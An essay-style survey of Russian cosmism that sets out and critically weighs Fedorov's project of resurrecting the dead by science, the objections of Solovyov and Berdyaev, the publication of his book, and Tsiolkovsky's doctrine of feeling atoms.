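# Russian cosmism and the project of perfecting the universe through reason

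## What Russian cosmism is

Russian cosmism is a label for a group of Russian thinkers, active between the 1850s and the 1940s, who thought humanity should bring nature under the control of reason, end death or suffering, and spread through the universe. The label first appeared in print around 1970, after all the major figures had died. Most accounts centre on three of them. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, wanted science to resurrect all the dead. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher who worked out the theory of the space rocket, thought that every atom can feel and that perfect beings should replace imperfect ones. Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist, described human thought as a geological force. The three never formed a school. According to *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (Siddiqi, 2016), Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky probably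 never spoke to each other, and Vernadsky probably never heard of Fedorov.

### The shared premise

Russian cosmists share the premise that nature is unfinished and that reason should complete it. In *Cosmism*, an entry in Filosofia, an online encyclopedia of Russian thought, Epstein (2021) defines cosmism as "a philosophy of active evolutionism". The definition rests on the factual claim that human thought is part of the cosmos and one of the causes of its further evolution. It also includes a claim about duty, that humans ought to use this power to regulate and transform what nature has so far done blindly.

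Fedorov held both without reservation. His Russian editor, Semenova (2005), writes in *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* that he thought evolution tends towards consciousness, and that nature begins to govern itself in human beings. He called the resulting task the regulation of nature. It starts with control of droughts and floods, extends to the climate and the motions of heavenly bodies, and finally includes control of death. One section of his main work opens with the words "Nature—This is our enemy".

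The premise needs qualifying for Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky. Tsiolkovsky thought only our part of the universe was unfinished. Young (2013) explains in *Navigating Spaceship Earth* that Tsiolkovsky saw the cosmos as already rational and hierarchical, with the Earth at an early, primitive stage and more advanced life elsewhere. As a scientist, Vernadsky firmly held the factual claim, but he held a milder form of the claim about duty and hardly saw nature as an enemy. He thought that humans, as the rational part of living matter, were responsible for the rest of it.

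### Three lives

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of Prince Pavel Gagarin and took his surname from his godfather. He taught history and geography in district schools from 1854 to 1868. He then worked in Moscow libraries, including from 1874 to 1898 at the Rumiantsev Museum, whose collection later became the Russian State Library. Readers there knew him for his exceptional learning. When someone ordered a few books, he would often add several more that turned out to be important. He lived on tea and hard rolls, slept on a trunk and gave away most of his salary. The philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the novelist Leo Tolstoy knew him and debated his ideas.

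According to Siddiqi, Fedorov published nothing in his lifetime. After his death, two disciples edited his papers into *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. The first volume appeared in 1906 in a run of 480 copies, which the editors gave away. The common task is to unite all people in controlling nature and resurrecting every ancestor.

Tsiolkovsky was nearly deaf and largely taught himself. He spent 1873 to 1876 reading in Moscow libraries, then taught in provincial towns, from 1892 in Kaluga. In 1903 he published the first coherent mathematical treatment of spaceflight by liquid-fuelled rocket. In the equation now named after him, which ignores gravity and air resistance, the speed a rocket can gain equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without. To double the speed gained with the same exhaust speed, an engineer has to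 square that ratio, which is why rockets consist mostly of fuel. The Soviet government granted him a pension in 1921, but he stayed poor and obscure for most of the next decade and received official honours only in his last years.

Tsiolkovsky wrote far more philosophy than rocket science. According to Siddiqi, he published 68 philosophical works in his lifetime, and a larger number stayed in manuscript. His philosophy combines monism, the view that everything is one kind of stuff with one set of laws, and panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of feeling or mind. Neither view entails the other; a monist can hold, for example, that the one stuff feels nothing. Tsiolkovsky thought that all matter feels, but that an atom in a stone, unlike one in a brain, is as good as unconscious. "I am not only a materialist, but also a panpsychist," he wrote.

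There is little evidence that Tsiolkovsky was Fedorov's pupil, though many accounts say he was. Tandy and Perry repeat the claim in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, and Young adds that Fedorov, a librarian, set the boy problems and guided his reading. Siddiqi checked the pencil draft of Tsiolkovsky's autobiography and found that he had only "noticed" a library employee, where the version printed after his death has "met". Tsiolkovsky mentioned Fedorov nowhere else in his writings. Their doctrines do not suggest a master and disciple either. Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, points out that Tsiolkovsky's answer to death, the survival of atoms, is incompatible with Fedorov's, the return of persons.

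Vernadsky was the only professional scientist of the three. The Conversation's *Russian Cosmism* credits him with founding geochemistry, the study of how chemical elements are distributed in the Earth and move through it. He also headed a state commission on Russia's natural productive forces, whose aims included the use of solar energy. He was a political moderate among radicals and turned down every chance to emigrate.

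Vernadsky's two main concepts are the biosphere and the noosphere. The biosphere is the zone of the Earth that living matter occupies and chemically transforms, for example when plants and microbes add oxygen to the air. The noosphere, from the Greek *nous*, mind, is the state of the biosphere once human thought and labour become a main geological force. Vernadsky developed the idea alongside two French thinkers, Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Epstein describes the noosphere as human thought acting as a factor within the biosphere. This wording is safer than Young's "sheath of mental energy around the planet", which makes the noosphere sound like a substance.

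### The setting

Russian cosmism draws partly on Orthodox Christianity. Orthodox Christians place Easter above every other feast, while Western Christians, according to Epstein, have given more weight to Christmas. Orthodox Christians also hope for *theosis*, or deification, of the body and the whole substance of the universe as well as the soul. A believer raised in this tradition already sees resurrection as central to the faith and the cosmos as something to be saved. Fedorov added that God intends humans to do this work, and he drew on the Church Fathers to argue for it. Tsiolkovsky was less tied to the tradition and mixed Christian ideas with many others, and Vernadsky was not religious in any traditional sense.

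The other influences on cosmism were modern. Russia industrialised quickly towards the end of the nineteenth century, and a mass market for popular science grew at the same time. One publisher, Soikin, issued more than 80 million books. Translations of Jules Verne sold widely, and Tsiolkovsky credited Verne with the first seeds of his idea of using rockets in space. Tsiolkovsky encountered Darwinism in a philosophical form. He owned two books by Ernst Haeckel, the German zoologist who built a monist world-view on evolution, and he borrowed ideas from Carl du Prel, a Bavarian mystic who applied natural selection to planets.

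Theosophy, the movement around Helena Blavatsky, promised a synthesis of science, religion and philosophy and told of messages from highly evolved beings. Kaluga was its most important Russian centre after St Petersburg. Hagemeister is certain that Tsiolkovsky knew theosophical writings and took formulas from them, though he concedes that scholars have hardly studied the influence.

These modern currents explain Tsiolkovsky much better than Fedorov. Semenova dates Fedorov's first spoken accounts of his ideas to 1851, eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* and more than twenty years before Blavatsky and her associates founded the Theosophical Society. Later reading may have influenced what Fedorov wrote from the 1870s on, but it cannot have been the source of his ideas.

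### Religious and scientific branches

Historians usually divide the cosmists into a religious and a scientific branch. An essay in the art journal e-flux puts Fedorov's followers of the 1920s and 1930s on the religious side, together with Solovyov and the religious philosophers Sergei Bulgakov, Nikolai Berdyaev and Pavel Florensky. Vernadsky is on the scientific side, with the physicist Nikolai Umov and with Alexander Chizhevsky, who tried to correlate sunspots with historical upheavals. *The Russian Cosmists* (Young, 2012) uses the same two groups and gives Fedorov chapters of his own.

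Tsiolkovsky is hard to classify. Young counts him among the scientists, while the e-flux essay gives him "a special place" outside both branches, which seems right. He wrote long commentaries on the Gospels from the standpoint of what he called scientific faith, reported signs in the sky from higher beings, and told the writer Viktor Shklovsky that he often talked with angels. Fedorov, an Orthodox believer, also fits the division poorly, because he wanted every science to become a science of resurrection.

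So the branches reflect a thinker's training and vocabulary better than his aims. A shared aim is hard to find across the whole group. Aleksandrov observes in *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism* that Tsiolkovsky, Chizhevsky and Vernadsky all rejected or ignored Fedorov's central doctrine, the resurrection of the dead, which left only his own followers to uphold it. He adds in a companion article, *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, that the leading cosmists had no common political programme and often held opposite views.

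Writers today often compare cosmism with transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to exceed human biological limits, including death. Epstein dates transhumanism to the 1980s in the West and says that cosmism "resonates" with it, which leaves open whether one came from the other. Opinion in Russia is divided. Aleksandrov regards the teaching of Fedorov's modern followers as transhumanism presented in Christian terms, while The Conversation reports that part of the country's elite promotes cosmism as the Russian alternative to transhumanism.

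### Where the three differ

The table compares the three positions. Vernadsky's entry under the first question is weak because the other two each diagnosed a single evil and he did not.

| | What is wrong with the world | What reason should do about it | What becomes of existing humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov | Death, and the blind natural forces that cause it; people's failure to treat one another, and the dead, as kin | Regulate nature and raise all the dead by human work | All are kept or brought back, in remade and immortal bodies; births come to an end |
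| Tsiolkovsky | Suffering, which imperfect forms of life undergo and cause | Breed perfect beings, settle space with them and eliminate imperfect life | The best give rise to a higher species; the rest die out, and their atoms pass into happier beings |
| Vernadsky | No single evil; the biosphere is in transition, and thought has only begun to direct it | Use science to guide the change, with responsibility for all living matter | They remain, as the thinking part of the biosphere |

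The sharpest disagreement is in the last column, and it stems from different views of who or what can benefit when the world improves. Fedorov thought the beneficiaries are persons. He argued that someone we love can't be replaced the way a citizen or a comrade can, and that the memory of the dead is no substitute for them. In his view, a perfect universe without one's own parents would therefore still be a failure.

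Tsiolkovsky described a human being as a temporary "realm" or "common home" of immortal atoms, which scatter at death and later join other bodies. If atoms are what enjoy and suffer, a person's death is no loss as long as the atoms go on to something better, and the end of a poor sort of life benefits them. Vernadsky wrote about living matter as a whole, over geological time spans in which individual lives are barely noticeable, and he drew no conclusion about which lives should continue.

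## Fedorov and the duty to resurrect the dead, 1851–1913

By his own recollection, Fedorov had his central idea in 1851, as a student in Odessa. A few months before he died in 1903, he wrote that fifty-two years had passed since "the birth of these thoughts". The earliest witness is Nikolai Peterson, a schoolteacher who became his disciple. Peterson recalled that when they first met, in March 1864, Fedorov was already describing a union of all people in the work of raising the dead. The idea changed little over the next forty years. Medzibrodszky (2014) remarks in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History* that Fedorov wrote about the same thing again and again, whatever his ostensible subject.

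Fedorov meant the resurrection of the dead literally. In March 1878 Dostoevsky, who knew the idea through Peterson, wrote to ask whether the unnamed thinker behind it expected the dead to return "in fact, in person, actually, in bodies". Drawing on George Young's studies of the cosmists, Sarah Young (2013) answers with an emphatic yes in *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected*. Fedorov began his main essay, on brotherhood and kinship, as a reply to the letter, but Dostoevsky died before Fedorov had finished it.

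### The argument

Fedorov's disciples assembled his book from drafts, letters and scraps of paper, and the argument never appears in it in order. Set out in order, it has four steps:

1. Death is an evil with natural causes, and human beings can remove those causes.
2. The living owe their lives to the dead.
3. Only restoring the dead to life repays the debt.
4. People must therefore turn all their knowledge into work on that restoration.

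Unlike most people who think death an evil, Fedorov did not think the evidence showed it to be unavoidable. He argued that this belief rests on induction from the deaths of our ancestors, and that no number of such deaths can show that death is unconditional. In his view, death depends on causes such as hunger and disease, and he traced both to human dependence on natural forces that nobody yet controls. When a volcano devastated Martinique in 1902, he blamed the deaths on scientists' incomplete understanding of eruptions.

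This reasoning proves less than Fedorov wanted. Billions of deaths are very good evidence that death is inevitable, and people would still grow old in a world without hunger or infection. He saw that the body cannot renew itself forever, and he wanted to rebuild it so that it could. But if death has causes, it follows only that scientists can study them, and the study may fail. According to Medzibrodszky, Fedorov never considered that human reason might be unable to tame nature.

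Fedorov's claim about debt relies on the Russian word *dolg*, which means both debt and duty and which he used in both senses at once. He wrote that we received our lives from our parents, who owed the same debt to theirs. Having children does not help, because "birth is passing on the debt – not repaying it". He thought it made matters worse, since he saw each birth as a seizure of the parents' lives, by which the species carries on while the individual dies.

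A reader may well doubt that people owe a debt for being alive, since nobody asks to be born and a gift doesn't have to be repaid. Fedorov's partial answer, as Epstein describes it in his entry in Filosofia, is that people must turn everything nature has granted them into something they have made by their own labour. On this view, a life received for nothing is not yet fully one's own. That may be a good ideal of adulthood, but it does not establish that anyone is owed a debt.

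His appeal to grief is stronger. Nearly everyone mourns a parent, and a person who mourns a father wants that father back. A cure for death that arrived in time for the grandchildren would not satisfy that wish. This explains why Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead as well as make the living immortal.

If the dead can return and the living owe it to them, studying the world without acting on it is a failure of duty. Fedorov considered the split between thought and action worse than the split between rich and poor. He traced it back to Greek philosophy and saw it in the separation of the learned from the unlearned. He dismissed philosophy as the "baby talk of humanity". His essay is a memorandum from the unlearned to the learned, and the fourth part of the Russian original, *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* (The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship), explains how the two groups could work together.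 Words cannot prove the dogma of resurrection, so believers and doubters could argue about it indefinitely. Once they treat it as a commandment, a duty of sons to fathers, they can leave the theoretical dispute behind and join in the same work.

### Active and passive resurrection

Russian has two words for resurrection that differ by a single letter. *Voskresenie* means rising from the dead, as Christians expect to do at the end of time, and *voskreshenie* means raising someone else. Medzibrodszky translates them as passive and active resurrection. Fedorov's project is the active kind, the raising of the dead by human work.

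Fedorov found his model in the Gospel story of Lazarus, whom Christ called back after he had died. Dobieszewski explains that for Fedorov, Christ's own resurrection, by contrast, was as incomprehensible to human beings as creation out of nothing. Fedorov added that human beings are not divinities and cannot work miracles. In his words, "Christ showed us what was to be done, but not how", and he looked to science for the method.

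Taras Zakydalsky, who wrote a 1976 dissertation on Fedorov, identified three properties of active resurrection. It is physical, it includes everyone, and it happens within the world by human means. He knew of no earlier thinker who had combined even two of these.

Fedorov thought God would raise the dead at a Last Judgement only if humanity failed to do the work itself. He regarded this outcome as a disaster, because sinners would suffer for ever and the righteous would have to watch. He compared the prophecy of judgement to Jonah's warning that God would destroy Nineveh. The Ninevites repented and God spared the city, so the warning served its purpose without coming true. Fedorov argued that the prophecy of judgement is likewise meant to improve people, and that it would be insolent to think Christ would be sorry if it went unfulfilled.

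This brings Fedorov close to the old doctrine of universal salvation, which the Church condemned in the sixth century in the version taught by Origen of Alexandria. It also raises the question of what is left for God to do. Sergei Golovanenko, a young theologian, argued in a Moscow church journal in 1913 and 1914 that Fedorov's teaching had no place for mystery or for anything beyond this world. Peterson defended his teacher, and Fedorov's writings supported him. In 1903 Fedorov wrote that humanity fulfils the will of God by re-creating what nature has destroyed. But Golovanenko's complaint was that the scheme would work the same way whether or not Fedorov believed this. Golovanenko was right on this point, which is largely why later readers with no religion could adopt the scheme.

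### From the weather to the stars

For Fedorov, the regulation of nature begins with the weather, because failed harvests kill people. In 1891, a year of famine in Russia, he seized on experiments that used explosives to try to make rain. Explosions do not produce rain, but the prospect gave him a practical starting point. Some people objected that rainmaking defied the will of God. Fedorov thought the objection foolish and considered it more Christian to fire gunpowder at clouds than at people.

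He wanted armies to do this work. They already had the explosives and the discipline, and conscription already reached ordinary men who would never attend university. Fedorov (1990), the English selection *What Was Man Created For?*, presents redirecting human energy from war to combating floods, droughts, earthquakes and hurricanes as one of his chief concerns. He did not ask states to disarm first. He expected that people with a common enemy in nature would lose their reasons for fighting one another. This was optimistic, since countries facing the same drought have often fought over water and land.

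The next stage is to collect the remains of the dead. Fedorov held that all matter is "the dust of the forefathers" and that its smallest particles keep some trace of the people they once belonged to. Since the particles have scattered across the solar system and perhaps further, recovering them requires spaceflight. Sarah Young quotes George Young's account of research teams travelling to the Moon, the planets and distant points of the universe. On Earth, the same work would centre on museums, which, according to Filosofia, Fedorov wanted to turn from stores of knowledge about the past into laboratories for re-creating it.

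The resurrection would go backwards through each family. Sons and daughters would restore their parents, who would restore theirs, and so on to the first human beings. Nobody would have to reconstruct a stranger from ten thousand years ago, because by then that person's own children would be alive to do it. The order also has a moral purpose, since children would repay their debt to the parents they owe it to. It would also give each newly raised person something to do straight away.

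Because the Earth could not hold all the resurrected generations, Fedorov planned to settle them on other worlds, in bodies redesigned for conditions that would kill a human being today. The places where the expeditions found remains would later become homes. Françoise Lesourd notes that Solovyov was struck by the "fantasticness" of this part of the project, but that Fedorov's worry about the Earth's resources running out now looks timely.

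Finally, Fedorov wanted humanity to take over everything that nature controlled, "including the courses of celestial bodies", and to steer the Earth instead of just riding on it. He wrote that until people had reshaped matter according to their idea of how the universe should be, it would remain a chaos of disintegrating particles and would not deserve the name "cosmos", which means "order" in Greek.

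Fedorov gave a sequence of stages and a reason for each, but left the methods to sciences that did not yet exist. He would have said this was because the learned were busy with other things. He complained that industry made "toys", chiefly to help men compete for women, and he expected rapid advances once everyone worked on the same problem. Concentrated effort sometimes produces such advances, but only where a solution is physically possible.

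### Malthus and the end of birth

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Abolishing death and resurrecting everyone who has ever lived seems to make this problem hopeless. Demographers usually estimate that more than 100 billion people have been born, over ten times the number now alive.

Fedorov believed that there was too little food, and he had no patience with the view, which he associated with city dwellers, that hunger is only a matter of distribution. If 100 people have 100 pounds of bread, he pointed out, no way of dividing it will give each of them two pounds. The supply therefore had to grow, first through control of the climate and later through the settlement of other worlds. He also hoped to change demand by remaking the human body to draw what it needed directly from its surroundings, roughly as a plant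 does, instead of eating other organisms.

The more important part of his answer is that births stop. Malthus's problem comes from growth, because a population that keeps doubling will outgrow any supply that does not. With no births or deaths, the population would be very large but fixed, and would need only a fixed amount of room and energy. The arithmetic works, but the transition is harder, because the world would have to support each resurrected generation while still developing the means to house the next.

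Fedorov would have wanted births to end even with unlimited room. He classed birth with death as part of blind nature, because people produce children without knowing how to make a human being. Active resurrection would create people consciously. He also thought birth and resurrection drew on the same energy, and he called for a "positive asceticism" that would turn the power to beget into the power to re-create. He never married, rejected erotic love, and described urban culture as a cult of women. His language is nearly always about sons and fathers. These attitudes limit a project that claims to include everyone, but his argument about debt does not depend on them, since mothers give life at least as much as fathers do.

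Fedorov's call for an end to birth also shows that the common task was for people who had already lived. He thought the living owed everything to them and nothing to people who might live. Someone who thinks a good life is worth creating for its own sake would see the end of birth as an enormous loss, but in Fedorov's view nobody loses anything by never being born.

### Against progress

Fedorov's attack on progress follows from the debt. He rejected the nineteenth-century belief that each generation improves on the one before and that the improvement justifies the sacrifices made for it. He thought this belief expressed the superiority that the living feel over the dead and the young over the old. To him, progress meant biologically that sons push out their fathers, and psychologically that they look down on the fathers they ought to love.

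*Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) collects Fedorov's main passages on progress, which describe it as "generational egoism" that "makes fathers and ancestors defendants" and their descendants the judges. The complaint is partly about fairness, since the judges chose the standard and rank highest by it, while the dead cannot reply. No verdict lasts, because each generation of judges will be judged by its own descendants. Fedorov said that this endless process condemns humanity to remain a minor.

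He also thought progress was a bad copy of nature. In evolution the new displaces the old without anyone intending it. Humans alone can act differently, but those who take evolution as a model for human life choose to repeat the process, and so make themselves "tools of the blind force of nature".

In his best-known statement on progress, Fedorov wrote that stagnation is death and regression is no paradise, but "progress is the true hell", and the truly human task is to rescue its victims. These victims are the people who suffered for improvements they would never enjoy. Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov had raised the same difficulty when he refused in protest to accept a future harmony built on present suffering, and the philosopher Sergei Bulgakov, writing around the turn of the century, called our descendants vampires who drink our blood. Fedorov proposed to bring the victims back to life.

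Chepurin and Dubilet read all this as a response to the famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which colonial rule and capitalism made far deadlier. The famines certainly shaped the main essay, but they cannot be the origin of the idea, because Peterson had heard it in 1864. After Fedorov's death, his other editor, Vladimir Kozhevnikov, found a scrap of paper that suggests an earlier source. It records a childhood memory of the pitch-black bread that peasants ate in a year of famine, and the child's horror at learning that people shoot each other in war.

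Fedorov's argument applies directly to any proposal to replace people with something better. Such a proposal also lets the newcomers or their admirers set the standard, and it sacrifices existing people for the new ones. Fedorov would have rejected it even if the newcomers were wiser and happier, because their happiness does nothing for the people they replaced.

A defender of progress can rightly answer that improvement need not involve contempt. Parents often want their children to live better than they did, and a vaccine takes nothing from those who died before it. Fedorov's own project is an enormous improvement. Jędrysko's Polish study *Dwa symbole. Dwie koncepcje postępu i diagnoza kryzysu współczesności N. F. Fiodorowa* (2014) finds two ideas of progress in him, and identifies the one he rejected as the primacy of the new over the old. He could accept progress that included earlier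 generations. But if active resurrection is impossible, no such progress is available. His principle then rules out every improvement equally, the vaccine along with the war, and gives no guidance on which improvements to make.

### Would it be the same person?

Fedorov's project depends on resurrecting the ancestors themselves. A perfect copy of a man's father would not give anything back to the father, and anyone who knew it was a copy would still mourn.

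Collecting a dead man's original particles would not guarantee that the man rebuilt from them was the same person. A living body constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, so most of a man's atoms at seventy are not the ones he had at twenty. In principle someone could gather both sets and build two men, who could not both be the father. Different people have also shared the same atoms. Augustine considered this problem in the fifth century, in the case of cannibalism, and decided that God would return the flesh to the person who had it first, a rule that would leave many later people without some of their original matter.

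Fedorov thought particles kept a trace of the person whose body they had formed. Bones do keep such a trace in their DNA, but a single carbon atom carries none. A person's identity, including their memories, lay in the arrangement of the particles, which decay destroys.

The idea that children would resurrect their parents suggests another method, using the child's body as a record of the parent. Modern genetics supports this only in part, because a child carries half of each parent's genes. Several children together preserve more, but rarely all of them. Even a complete set of a parent's genes would produce only the equivalent of an identical twin, who would be a different person.

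Fedorov's best reply was to materialists, who claimed that the body is a machine and produces consciousness as the liver produces bile. He answered that, if so, reassembling the machine would bring consciousness back, and their own words obliged them to try. This is a fair challenge to anyone who holds that view. But if the arrangement of the atoms is what matters, the original atoms are unnecessary, and the expeditions to the planets should look for information about the dead instead, as later versions of the idea proposed. This brings back the problem of two men with an equal claim to be the same father, because the same record could be used twice.

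As a Christian, Fedorov could also suppose that God preserves the soul while human beings restore the body. That would settle the question of identity, but it would leave the decisive part to God, which active resurrection was meant to avoid. He also wanted the resurrected to have new, self-renewing bodies, so he cannot have thought that keeping the old body unchanged was essential. He does not seem to have had a settled view of what makes a resurrected person the same person who died, although his moral argument depends more on such a view than on rocket technology.

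### Solovyov, Berdyaev and those who would refuse

Vladimir Solovyov was at first enthusiastic about the project, accepting it "unconditionally and without any discussion" in an 1881 letter that called Fedorov his teacher and spiritual father. In another letter he objected that physical resurrection could not be the aim by itself. He wrote that resurrecting humanity at the stage of cannibalism, when people still try to devour one another, would be both impossible and undesirable. He believed that people had to change morally first, and that religion had to bring about this change.

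Fedorov answered that the work itself changes people. To raise the dead, humanity has to end its wars and recognise every stranger as a relative, so nobody could complete the task while still at the stage of cannibalism. Stepanova describes the goal as turning "an immoral and mortal person into a moral and immortal personality". Fedorov thought that waiting for a spiritual change meant waiting for ever, and he criticised Solovyov for having no practical plan to bring it about.

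This deals with the people who do the raising. It is less convincing about those they raise, who have done none of the work and might return as murderous as they were when they died. The order of the programme helps a little, because each person raised must immediately start raising his own parents and so takes part in the labour that is supposed to improve him. But it remains unclear whether a murderer would take part, or what his victims, alive again, would think of his return.

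Fedorov's followers were reluctant to admit that he and Solovyov had disagreed. In 1912 the philosopher Evgenii Trubetskoy published an article arguing that Solovyov shared Fedorov's goal but doubted his scientific methods. Peterson replied in the same journal the following year. He said that he had written the manuscript Solovyov read and that it described those methods, so accepting the project meant accepting them too. Trubetskoy answered that for Solovyov the real means of resurrection were religion and the Church. Solovyov's remark about cannibalism suggests that Trubetskoy was right.

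Nikolai Berdyaev's 1915 essay *The Religion of Resuscitative Resurrection* contains some of the warmest praise Fedorov ever received. Berdyaev saw in him a Russian refusal to accept the loss of even one person, and thought the West readily accepted the loss of many. But he found Fedorov's view of evil far too simple. Fedorov attributed evil to ignorance and blind nature, which knowledge and organisation could overcome. Berdyaev believed that people also choose evil freely and knowingly, and that no control over matter can prevent this. For the same reason, he thought Fedorov's scheme gave too little place to redemption through the cross, in which a Christian passes through death rather than avoiding it.

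Fedorov might have answered that scarcity and the fear of dying give evil will much of its force, and that nobody can know how much would remain without them. That reply is reasonable but incomplete. Berdyaev's objection becomes more serious the better the science works, because Fedorov's project would give people control of the weather, the planets and one another's bodies, and even a little remaining ill will could then do great harm.

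Berdyaev noticed that Fedorov habitually described things as they ought to be under the names of things that exist. Fedorov defended autocracy, for example, but according to Berdyaev the autocracy he had in mind had nothing to do with any past or present one. This clears Fedorov of some charges of being a reactionary, but it also makes his assurances hard to test, since real armies and states would carry out the project.

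Fedorov's common task requires everyone's labour, including that of people who would rather not take part. It makes no allowance for a couple who want a child or for a dead person who was glad to be finished with life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Fedorov's demand that we refuse ourselves "the right to set ourselves apart" and have no goal except the common task. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov treats him as partly a forerunner of Stalinism because he wanted to transform human life so completely.

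Fedorov did not advocate compulsion. He denied that "a society that cannot make do without surveillance, coercion, and punishment" could be called adult, and he expected people to join once they understood whose children they were. He also wrote that union "does not absorb but exalts each individual", in a passage that the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* reprints. It is much less clear what should happen to someone who understands all this and still declines.

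Nobody can ask the dead beforehand whether they want to be resurrected. A defender of Fedorov could reply that parents do not ask their children before giving them life either, and that children who resurrected their parents would be returning life on the same terms. The resurrected could then decide for themselves whether they wanted to live, but if Fedorov had abolished death, they could not choose to die.

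### Publication

George Young lists a few articles in provincial journals that express ideas like Fedorov's, but none carries Fedorov's name. Fedorov kept some of his notes in a sack that he also used as a pillow. People usually attribute his reluctance to publish to modesty. Medzibrodszky adds that it also came from Fedorov's doctrine that nearly everything in a book comes from earlier generations, so an author who claims to own it is claiming what belongs to the dead.

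Fedorov's editors chose the title *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. Kozhevnikov seems to have proposed it, although Peterson told him in a letter that Fedorov would have disliked the word "philosophy". The two also edited heavily, sometimes joining fragments found in different places, and Peterson had taken down parts of the text from dictation. George Young therefore considers the book the joint work of three men. The exact wording may not always be Fedorov's, but there is little reason to doubt that the main idea is his, because he repeated it too often for an editor to have invented it.

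The first volume came out in Verny, now Almaty in Kazakhstan. The cover is dated 1906, but the 480 copies did not appear until April 1907. They carried the words "Not to be sold", and the editors gave up all copyright and asked readers to spread the contents in any way they could. The second volume followed in Moscow in 1913, priced at two and a half roubles. The editors planned a third but ran short of money. Kozhevnikov died in 1917 and Peterson in 1919, and the volume never appeared.

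## Tsiolkovsky's universe of feeling atoms, 1914–1935

In 1914, a year after the second volume of Fedorov's book came out, Tsiolkovsky began printing philosophical booklets in Kaluga. Like Fedorov, he had an answer to death, but in his view there was nobody to resurrect, because he thought that the matter of a person's body does the feeling and goes on to feel in other bodies forever.

Tsiolkovsky paid for the booklets himself and printed few copies, so later writers disagree about how many titles there were. The total depends on what one counts as a work, but he published far more cosmic philosophy in his lifetime than the two works stated in the 2015 English edition of his *Theorems of Life*. M. N. Belgorodsky, in the preface to a 1991 Moscow reprint of three of the booklets, names thirteen from 1914 to 1931, of which only a couple sound technical. Hagemeister cites six of the same titles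 with their dates. Siddiqi writes that Tsiolkovsky published "quite a bit" of his thinking about humanity's place in the cosmos in the 1910s and 1920s. Klafkowski's *Citizen of the Universe* (2017) puts philosophy at half of Tsiolkovsky's published works.

### From starlight to feeling

Tsiolkovsky's argument starts with what stars are made of. In *Scientific Ethics* (1930) he notes that starlight carries the spectral lines of gases found on Earth, that meteorites contain earthly elements, and that planets formed from the same clouds as their suns. He concludes that the whole universe is made of the same ninety or so elements. He thought these were made of hydrogen, hydrogen of protons and electrons, and those perhaps of particles of ether, the thin medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. The ether does not exist, and the discovery of the neutron in 1932 complicated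 the rest, but he was right that a few kinds of particle make up stars, stones and brains.

Next he argued that any piece of this matter can become part of something alive. He imagined a sealed transparent globe containing air, damp soil, plants and a few intelligent animals. The animals eat the plants, the plants take up the animals' waste, and the same matter passes through living bodies again and again. He also imagined a single creature with chlorophyll under a transparent skin, which would live on sunlight and recycle its own waste. He concluded that everything is alive, and that a stone is matter between lives. But the argument shows only that matter can become part of a living thing, not that it is already alive, just as iron ore can become part of a clock without being able to tell the time beforehand.

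Tsiolkovsky's most important step is to claim that feeling never stops at any level of nature. *Theorems of Life*, which he typed between 1928 and 1930, lists sixteen levels, from mammals through fish, worms, bacteria and plants to the chemical elements and the ether. One animal may feel a trillion times less than another, but he saw no point in the series where the amount could drop to exactly zero. However, a gradual series can end in zero. A single water molecule is not liquid, for example, even though nobody can say how many molecules it takes to make a liquid.

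Tsiolkovsky also cited the way lifeless bodies react to heat, pressure and electricity as evidence that matter feels, but his own definitions undermine this argument. The blogger plawiuk (2021), in *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovsky Monism of the Universe*, reprints a passage in which Tsiolkovsky defines sensitivity as the ability to sense pleasant and unpleasant things and warns the reader not to confuse it with responsiveness, which is "something else entirely" and belongs to all bodies. By these definitions, a metal bar that expands when heated is not evidence that metal feels.

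Tsiolkovsky's *Citizens of the Universe* (1933) contains a better argument, though only in a sentence or two. If nothing exists except matter, and feeling exists, then matter must feel. Panpsychists today start from much the same thought. Morozov (2025), in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, explains that science can derive the properties of water from its molecules, but that no outside description of a brain seems to explain why its owner experiences anything. If the brain's parts already have some rudimentary experience, the experience of the whole does not have to appear from nowhere.

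*The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* (Gottlieb and Fischer 2024) describes a popular version of panpsychism that starts from the limits of physics. Physicists can say what mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves, and the panpsychist proposes that they are simple forms of experience. Many philosophers reject this proposal, but the case for it is much stronger than Tsiolkovsky's argument from a series of ever simpler creatures, and it reaches nearly the same conclusion.

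### Citizens and their unions

If all matter feels, the things that feel and endure are its smallest parts, which Tsiolkovsky called the "citizens" of the universe. Molecules, cells, animals and people are unions of these citizens. When a union breaks up, its citizens survive, as people survive the collapse of a state.

Tsiolkovsky warned readers not to credit an atom with memory, reason or will, since it only reflects what goes on around it. He compared an atom in a stone to a gramophone record at rest, and an atom in a brain to a record that is playing. He also compared the atom to a traveller who crosses a featureless desert half asleep and sometimes stops at a hotel. The hotels stand for animals, and their quality varies greatly. He thought an animal's capacity to suffer or enjoy depended mainly on the size and organisation of its brain, so an insect feels little and a calculating machine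 hardly anything.

Tsiolkovsky had trouble saying which particle was the citizen of his universe. He believed that the universe had always existed and that matter had always been growing more complex, so every particle known to science must have parts. In *Scientific Ethics* he still provisionally chose the atom of ether and called it indivisible. Three years later, in *Citizens of the Universe*, he wrote that a single self exists only in a truly indivisible atom, but that there is hardly any such thing. Belgorodsky noticed this difficulty and added that when Tsiolkovsky writes that "we" will live again, the atom begins to look like a monad, Leibniz's indivisible unit of mind, with a personality that Tsiolkovsky had denied it.

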